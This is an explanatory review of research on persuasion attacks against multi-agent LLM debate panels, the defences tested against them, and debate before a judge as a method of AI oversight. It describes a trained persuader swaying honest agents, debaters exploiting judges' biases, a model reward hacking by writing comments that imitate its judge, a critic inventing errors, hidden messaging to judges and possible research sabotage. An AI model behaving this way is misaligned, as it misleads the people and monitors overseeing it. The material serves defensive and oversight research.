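In *Persuasion from Within*, a panel member that was trained to persuade and kept to one wrong answer cut the accuracy of three Qwen3.5-9B agents from 68.9% to 25.4%. The strongest earlier method cut it to 42.8%. The panel answered difficult multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The attacker controlled that member's messages and had records of earlier debates, but had no access to the other agents' weights. The figures exclude the persuader's own answers, so the whole loss came from honest agents changing theirs.

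The researchers tried three filters that hid suspicious messages from the honest agents, but the best one brought accuracy back to only 46.1%. They also had a language model read the transcripts to find the persuader, but its accusations were unreliable. It identified the persuader in 13.0% of debates and accused some agent in 20.5% of debates where everyone was honest.

### Training agents on their own attack-free answers

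The defence that worked in this study changes the honest agents. The researchers ran the persuader against the panel on a separate set of questions and saved what each honest agent had read before each reply. They then looked up that agent's answer from the same round of an attacker-free debate on the same question. Next, the agent's model wrote four new replies to the attacked debate, and eight more if none matched the attacker-free answer. The researchers labelled matching replies "consistent" and all others "swayed".

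Whenever a point in a debate produced both kinds of reply, they made a pair from one of each. This gave 6,296 pairs, of which they used 5,652 for training and held back the rest. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same input and adjusts the model to favour one over the other. For a consistent reply y⁺ and a swayed reply y⁻, both written after reading the debate h, DPO minimises:

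loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|h) / π₀(y⁺|h)) − log(π(y⁻|h) / π₀(y⁻|h))])

Here π is a reply's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value in this study, the loss falls to 0.49 if the consistent reply becomes ten times as likely and the swayed one a tenth as likely. A small β lets the model move further from the original before a pair stops influencing it. Both replies come from the agent's own model, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

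| Honest agents | No attacker | Trained persuader | Strongest earlier persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 25.4% | 42.8% |
| After DPO | 71.3% | 68.8% | 68.1% |

The trained agents lost 2.5 points to the persuader, while the original agents lost 43.5. The trained agents had faced only an earlier version of that persuader in training, so their resistance carried over to the other persuader, which was new to them.

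However, the researchers didn't retrain the persuader against the improved agents, and an attacker who could study those agents might do better. They also left debates with several cooperating attackers, and debates that a judge decides, to future work.

### When the consistent answer is wrong

The labelling rule rewards an agent for giving its attack-free answer, whether or not that answer is right. Even without an attacker, the original agents ended with a wrong answer 31.1% of the time on the test questions. If the training questions were about as hard, a sizeable share of the pairs may have taught the agents to keep wrong answers. If an agent was wrong in the attack-free debate but a colleague persuades it of the correct answer in the attacked one, the rule also labels the corrected reply "swayed". Dropping such pairs would be easy on questions with known answers, but the method would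 then need those answers.

The rule is still milder than teaching an agent never to change its mind. It compares replies from the same round, so the agent learns to give the answer it would have reached by then in an honest debate. If that debate had moved it to a better answer, the better answer counts as the consistent one.

Accuracy without an attacker rose by 2.4 points, which suggests that the training did no harm in honest debates. It doesn't show that the agents still learn from each other, because debate between copies of one model adds little accuracy, and a panel whose members ignored one another might score just as well. Adding a stronger, honest agent to the debate would test this better. The Llama copies that debated with an honest gpt-oss-120b gained about 27 points by deferring to it, and agents that had learned to distrust any persistent dissenter would lose much of that gain.

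### Training agents to accept corrections too

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, producing a tree of possible conversations. A reply earned a point for a correct answer, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it, so even a bare "I disagree" could score well if it led to correct answers later. The researchers then used DPO to train models to favour the higher-scoring replies, balancing examples of resisting and accepting.

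For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. In half of the test cases, a model had the right answer and heard a wrong one, and in the other half it was the reverse. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

| Training | Right when the other speaker was wrong | Right when the other speaker was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
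| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections, and on average it didn't improve resistance. Results varied widely between training runs, and after some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. A smaller Llama became more resistant with this training, but balanced training helped it more. Only Mistral-7B resisted better after resist-only training than after balanced training.

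Balanced training also made a mixed pair more reliable. When the original 70-billion-parameter Llama debated an 8-billion-parameter one, the pair's accuracy depended on which spoke first, because the first speaker was also the first to face the other's answer. The accuracy gap between the two speaking orders was 82% of the difference in the models' solo accuracy, but only 18% when the larger model had received balanced training.

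The probabilities that a balanced model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted whether it would switch with about 96% accuracy. The model had learned to compare how plausible the two answers looked to it. This works if the model can recognise a right answer that it failed to produce, but it protects less when a wrong answer looks more plausible than the right one.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that this limit matters more for some topics than others. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about safety and general knowledge. Over three turns, a user argued against the model's answer, trying to mislead the model if the answer was right and to correct it if the answer was wrong.

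| Questions and training | Right before persuasion | Right answers given up | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, none | 72.0% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety, resist only | 90.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety, both | 89.0% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| Knowledge, none | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge, resist only | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Knowledge, both | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers, probably because it seldom knew the answer to begin with. The trained models made few initial mistakes on safety questions, so their correction acceptance rates for safety are based on only about 50 questions, each tried with seven styles of argument.

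Resist-only training isn't always the worse choice. On safety, the resist-only model was right on 89.4% of all questions after misleading persuasion and 90.2% after correct persuasion. The balanced model scored 76.5% and 96.7%. If q is the probability that the persuader is misleading, the balanced model does better when:

6.6 × (1 − q) > 12.9 × q, so q < 34%

The same calculation for knowledge gives a threshold of 66%. (Neither threshold is in the paper.) A panel that screens requests and is constantly under attack might therefore do better with stubborn reviewers. But such reviewers gain little from debating, and a vote on their first answers would take less compute.

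Instructing a model to resist persuasion is a poor substitute for training it to do so. When Tan and colleagues told the untrained model to be cautious and weigh the evidence, it still gave up 81.1% of its right answers on safety and 94.8% on knowledge. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), asking models to reflect before revising made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off when they instructed models to hold firm.

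Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, may better balance resisting peers with accepting their corrections. The models in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) lost more correct answers to peer influence than they gained from corrections. One form of reinforcement learning improved their use of corrections while keeping their resistance within a percentage point of its level before training. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the narrower skill of judging which peers are reliable.

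### SentinelNet: excluding the lowest-scoring members

An operator can also leave the agents as they are and control whose messages they read. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, gave each protected agent a detector, a small language model that assigns a credit score to every message. They trained it on more than 100,000 pairs from simulated attacks, teaching it to score accurate contributions above misleading ones on the same question. In each round, a protected agent does the following:

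1. It scores every member's message in light of the question and a summary of the debate so far.
2. It ranks the members and adds the k lowest-scoring ones to its blacklist.
3. It discards messages from everyone on the blacklist, now and in all later rounds.
4. It summarises the remaining messages and writes its own reply.

Each agent keeps its own blacklist, so an attacker can't disable the defence by taking over one central component. The detector added about 5% to the running time.

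Feng and Pan tested panels of five honest and three malicious members on six benchmarks. Against persuasive attacks, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the third round. Accuracy reached 90–94% against the three types of attack used to train the detector, and 83–88% against three types not used in training. Without an attack, it was 97–98%.

The detector's accuracy ranged from 85.9% to 92.1% in Feng and Pan's detailed results, although their summary describes detection as close to 100% within two rounds. The detector wrongly flagged 8–13% of honest members and missed 9–14% of malicious ones. In a panel of this size, it would exclude roughly one honest member every two debates and miss roughly one attacker every three.

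The ranking also has no minimum standard, so an agent blacklists the k lowest-scoring members even if everyone is honest, and it never lets them back. If the detector mistakes an unusual answer for an unreliable one, the agent stops hearing the only member who noticed something important.

The detector learned from questions with known answers, so it partly judges whether a message is correct. Borderline requests have no agreed answers to train on, and these are the cases where a panel most needs help. Feng and Pan also argue that SentinelNet would resist attackers who imitate good messages, introduce errors gradually or collude, but they don't test this.

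### Free-MAD: scoring answers across rounds

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*, dropped the requirement that a panel reach agreement. Their agents look for specific errors in one another's reasoning and change their answers only if they find a clear mistake in their own. They may not treat majority support as a reason to switch. Ordinary software then scores every answer that came up during the debate, not just the final ones:

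| Event | Effect on the answer's score |
|---|---|
| An agent gives it as a first answer | +20 |
| An agent keeps it in revision k | +20 / (k + 1) |
| An agent switches to it in revision k | +30 / (k + 1) |
| An agent abandons it in revision k | −25 / (k + 1) |

The highest score wins, and ties are broken at random. Switching adds more to a score than staying does because Cui and colleagues assume that agents who aren't seeking agreement switch only for a good reason. Later revisions count less because the pressure to conform grows as agents read more.

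A fixed stance exposes the weakness of that assumption. Suppose that one member of a panel of five always gives the same wrong answer and the four honest members start out right. The right answer begins with 80 points and the wrong one with 20. If two honest members switch at the first revision, the scores are:

right: 80 − 2 × 12.5 + 2 × 10 = 75

wrong: 20 + 2 × 15 + 10 = 60

The wrong answer would win a final vote by three to two, but Free-MAD still returns the right one. If three honest members switch, the wrong answer wins by 75 to 52.5. In a panel of three, it wins by 45 to 37.5 after a single switch. A vote on the first answers would have chosen the right answer in all these cases. Free-MAD's score treats each switch as a correction, but a persuasive attacker makes members switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

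On ordinary questions, the scoring did more than the instructions to resist conformity. After one revision, average accuracy was:

| Debate | Majority vote on final answers | Score across rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| With instructions against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

After two revisions, the instructions made no real difference with a majority vote (62.5% with them, 62.7% without), while scoring added 6 to 8 points. Part of that gain may come from breaking ties, since most panels had four members and majority voting has to pick an answer arbitrarily when they split evenly. Weaker models also became rigid under the instructions and failed to adopt better reasoning on some mathematics problems.

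Cui and colleagues also report that Free-MAD is robust to attack. In their experiment, they stopped half of the agents from receiving messages, though the others could still read what those agents wrote. Free-MAD kept its accuracy, while the majority-vote systems lost up to 20%. The attack didn't involve persuasion, and no agent deliberately defended a wrong answer, so the result is little evidence of how Free-MAD would handle a member with a fixed stance.

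### The one-third threshold and what it guarantees

Several defences for panels borrow from Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computer science about reaching agreement when some machines send false or contradictory messages. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. They proved that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be certain of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. With n machines, of which f are faulty, the condition is:

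n > 3f

Tolerating one faulty machine therefore takes at least four machines, and tolerating two takes at least seven. Suppose there are only three, and the commander tells machine A to attack while machine B tells A that the commander ordered a retreat. A receives the same messages whether the commander gave contradictory orders or B is lying, so it can't identify the faulty machine. With a fourth machine, A gets another report and can follow the majority.

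The theorem guarantees that honest machines reach the same decision and that they follow an honest commander's order, but not that the order is sensible. If every honest machine starts with the same wrong value, a working protocol makes them all decide on that value.

The theorem also assumes that honest machines can't be persuaded, because they pass on and count messages by a fixed procedure. An honest language model that accepts a false argument is still following its instructions, but it now supports the attacker's answer. The panel in *Persuasion from Within* had four members, one of them an attacker, so it satisfied n > 3f, but the majority answer of its honest members was right only 25.6% of the time, down from 69.1%. Once two of the three honest members accept the wrong answer, a protocol will return that answer even if it counts every message correctly.

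The threshold is also designed for traitors who send different messages to different machines. In most debates, traitors can't do this because every member reads the same text. When compromised members in *MADBench* did tell other members different things, they changed fewer answers than when they all defended the same answer.

The three filters that fell short against the trained persuader come from this tradition. The most effective one makes each agent ignore the dissenting answer with the least support. But once two of three honest agents have given in, it makes both of them ignore the only one still defending the right answer. Another, adapted from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), hides from each agent any members less confident than it is, and left accuracy at 32.3%. The third, from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), has the receiving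 agent score each message, so that a faulty member can't simply claim to be confident, and left accuracy at 36.8%.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* reports that groups of language model agents often tolerate more malicious members than the one-third limit allows, up to six out of seven on school mathematics problems. But with six malicious members, the remaining agent has no other honest member to agree with, so the result is better evidence that a model can keep an arithmetic answer it can check than that a group can agree despite faults.

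Language models don't reliably reach even the agreement that the theorem guarantees. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees assume predictable, verifiable behaviour and a fixed number of faulty machines. Language models respond differently from one run to the next, and an attack can spread between them. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on a number that one of them had proposed at the start. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Without a malicious member, the groups succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. For the larger of the two models, mentioning that malicious members might be present lowered success from 75.4% to 59.1%. Warnings like those in Free-MAD could therefore make it harder for an honest panel to agree.

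When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

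## Debate before a judge as a way to supervise AI

In an older kind of debate, the agents don't have to agree. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a human judge picks the winner. They wanted to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check unaided, a problem researchers now call scalable oversight. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters, as long as the debate helps the judge recognise the right side.

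### The rules

The simplest version works as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

The debate serves only to train the systems. Afterwards, a user can ask for an answer without one.

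In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check that last claim rather than compare every destination. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

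The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" compares debate to a hierarchy in the theory of computation. A judge that can run only quick checks can solve problems in P by itself. If an AI system proposes solutions for it to check, the judge can also handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find. Each further round of objection and reply lets the judge settle more problems. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, it can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical number of steps.

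For example, suppose Alice gives a wrong total for the number of primes below a million. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and one primality test instead of a million tests. The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that follows a fixed procedure without error, so Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy for debates with human judges.

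### A fixed stance by design

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments assign the sides instead, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. In both versions, a debater is supposed to keep its answer until the debate ends.

The first experiment suggests that holding the liar to one answer can help the honest debater. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small image classifier. One debater argued for the true digit, and the two took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, six in total. With six random pixels instead, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. The honest debater won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

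In a consensus panel, every member is both an advocate and a judge. When an honest member gives in to an agent held to a fixed verdict, the panel loses both a correct vote and an argument for the right answer. In a judged debate, the opponent has no vote and loses by giving in. The agent with the fixed verdict can win only by persuading the judge, so protection depends on the opponent's ability to find flaws and the judge's ability to assess them. In many panels, a judge decides but members can still change sides, so the judge reads a one-sided transcript if the honest members have already given in.

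The results on conformity between agents therefore don't apply to the debaters, and neither does the arithmetic of a vote that never changes. The limit of one faulty member in three doesn't apply either, because a debate between one liar and one honest debater is working as intended.

Other weaknesses of multi-agent debate do carry over to debate before a judge. Misleading text in a request can mislead the judge as well as the debaters. The debaters are often copies of one model, so the opponent may share the blind spot that produced the error. A judge can also be swayed by how an argument is presented, as when a senior title led the arbiter in the study by Mao and colleagues to adopt dangerous advice. Finally, an attacker who controls the judge can dictate the result, as with a compromised orchestrator.

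### Judges who couldn't read the text

The best-known evidence for judged debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debates were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater argued for one of them over three rounds. A tool marked quotations that appeared in the story.

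The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right half of the time and wrong the other half, while the judge asks questions. The judges' accuracy was:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model playing the judge rated highest. In debates, this helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent, so the judge's accuracy rose. Accuracy fell in consultancies, where no opponent replies.

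However, the design favoured the honest side, because the story contained the answer to each question and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Some of the benefit may have come from hearing the relevant passages rather than from the contest between the debaters.

### Judges who could see the problem

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that advantage. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. A critic first chose whether to agree with the solution, then argued for its view. The table compares this setup with consultancy, using a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight.

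| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it isn't clear which matters more. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique would have given most of the benefit with less computation.

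People seem to gain from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and led about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing between two answers. After consultancy, accuracy was about 50%. Among language model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

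The same study shows that a jury of AI judges can have the same problem as a consensus panel. When several similar model judges discussed a debate, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in a wrong minority switched to the right one, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse. With human judges, a weighted vote among several worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. An operator who wants several AI judges would probably do better to collect their votes separately than to let copies of one model deliberate.

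How a debater argues can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to solve detective stories by reading AI debates. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimate may be high, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. No single device had a clear effect.

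Such effects could cancel out if both debaters are equally good at rhetoric and rhetoric works as well for true claims as for false ones, but the debate would still be noisier for the judge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers related evidence from one-to-one conversations. Language models were about equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener had little confidence, and arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped human persuaders. These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

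### Flaws that nobody can find

Even a careful judge can't help if the honest debater can't find the flaw in an argument. An argument is obfuscated when neither debater can feasibly locate the error, even though both may know the argument is wrong. Researchers saw such arguments in experiments before 2021, and the following example shows why they are hard to answer.

A liar claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The liar divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, and the honest debater has a one in ten chance of guessing which one to challenge. If the liar splits the chosen range into ten again,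 and then once more, the chance of finding the flaw is one in a thousand.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches a statement that a human can judge. The prover earns points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error.

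In the example, the estimator no longer has to find the flaw. It can estimate that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each range. Suppose the prover picks a range and argues that 10% is too high. If the judge could check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 point nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time. A prover that can't find the flaw either would therefore gain nothing on average.

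The cost is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing slight doubt about many subclaims. The protocol therefore promises success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being changed to the wrong answer. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with a probability of at most:

ρ × ε

If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, meaning that a 1% chance of error in each study can overturn the conclusion at most 4% of the time. A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so the same 1% chance of error in each step could overturn it every time if no two steps are ever wrong at once. Without stability, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false one.

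An early version of the main theorem used an incorrect definition of stability, which the researchers have since corrected. The guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, so an attacker can look for questions where it fails and ask only those.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example with false results. They make four main claims:

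1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Further training during use keeps its error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate a few errors.

Each claim needs further assumptions, and the panel experiments bear on only some of them:

| Assumption | Bearing of the panel experiments |
|---|---|
| The debaters don't avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | None, because debate didn't train the panels |
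| Liars can't win with obfuscated arguments | Little, because the questions mostly had short, checkable answers |
| Small errors in subclaims don't overturn the conclusion | None |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Indirect, because model judges were open to titles and confident language |
| The AI that stands in for human judges is accurate and doesn't collude with the debaters | Some, because different models share many errors, though this isn't collusion |
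| Further training keeps up with changes during use | None |
| Serious harm would take many bad actions | Some, because a panel can adopt a harmful action that began as one member's mistake |

Shared errors also matter for a safeguard in the sketch, which requires a research paper written by the system to pass every one of several debates held by a checking model before anyone uses it. If each debate misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and the misses are independent, five debates all miss it once in 100,000 cases. If the debates always miss the same flaws, all five miss it in one case out of ten. Copies of one model on a panel share many errors, so repeated debates between copies probably give much less protection than independent debates would.

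A debater could also cause harm without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that in one theoretical protocol, a debater can win with acceptably accurate statements while choosing among them to convey unrelated information to the judge. Buhl and colleagues accept that debate might miss claims that are true but misleading. They also say their argument isn't strong with current techniques, and they don't yet know how to guarantee that debaters explore good strategies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such safety cases more broadly for departing from established practice, which considers hazards throughout a system's life.

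### Prompted panels and trained debaters

Defenders of debate can reply that panel experiments don't test their proposal. The panels mostly consist of ordinary models told to discuss a question, and nothing rewards an honest member for exposing a bad argument. The theory concerns debaters that have trained against each other until they reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. A model that gives in to a confident panel member is far from equilibrium. The defence in *Persuasion from Within* supports this reply, since training made the honest agents much harder to sway, although it didn't teach them to win debates.

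The best direct evidence comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, for example by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. In the debate version, they also trained the same model as a critic and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy then stayed near its peak for much longer.

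Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). Accuracy also didn't collapse, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Training also gave the critic something close to a fixed stance. The critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early on it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything because conceding lowered its reward. The solver's accuracy still held up. In another test, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers, much like the compromised members in many panel experiments. It learned to ignore those instructions because it could win more easily with a correct solution. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a system that had learned to be deceptive might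 be harder to correct than one with a hostile prompt.

The judge remained the weak point. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. With a weaker judge, a critic instructed to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge believed it. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. Their tests cover only mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. Persuasive falsehoods may be harder to reject on questions of value.

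The defenders' reply is therefore strong against evidence that honest panel members give in, because training can reward a debater for not giving in. It is weaker against evidence about judges, because training also rewards debaters for finding a judge's weaknesses. It offers little reassurance to an operator who runs a panel of ordinary prompted models, because those models haven't had the training the argument depends on.
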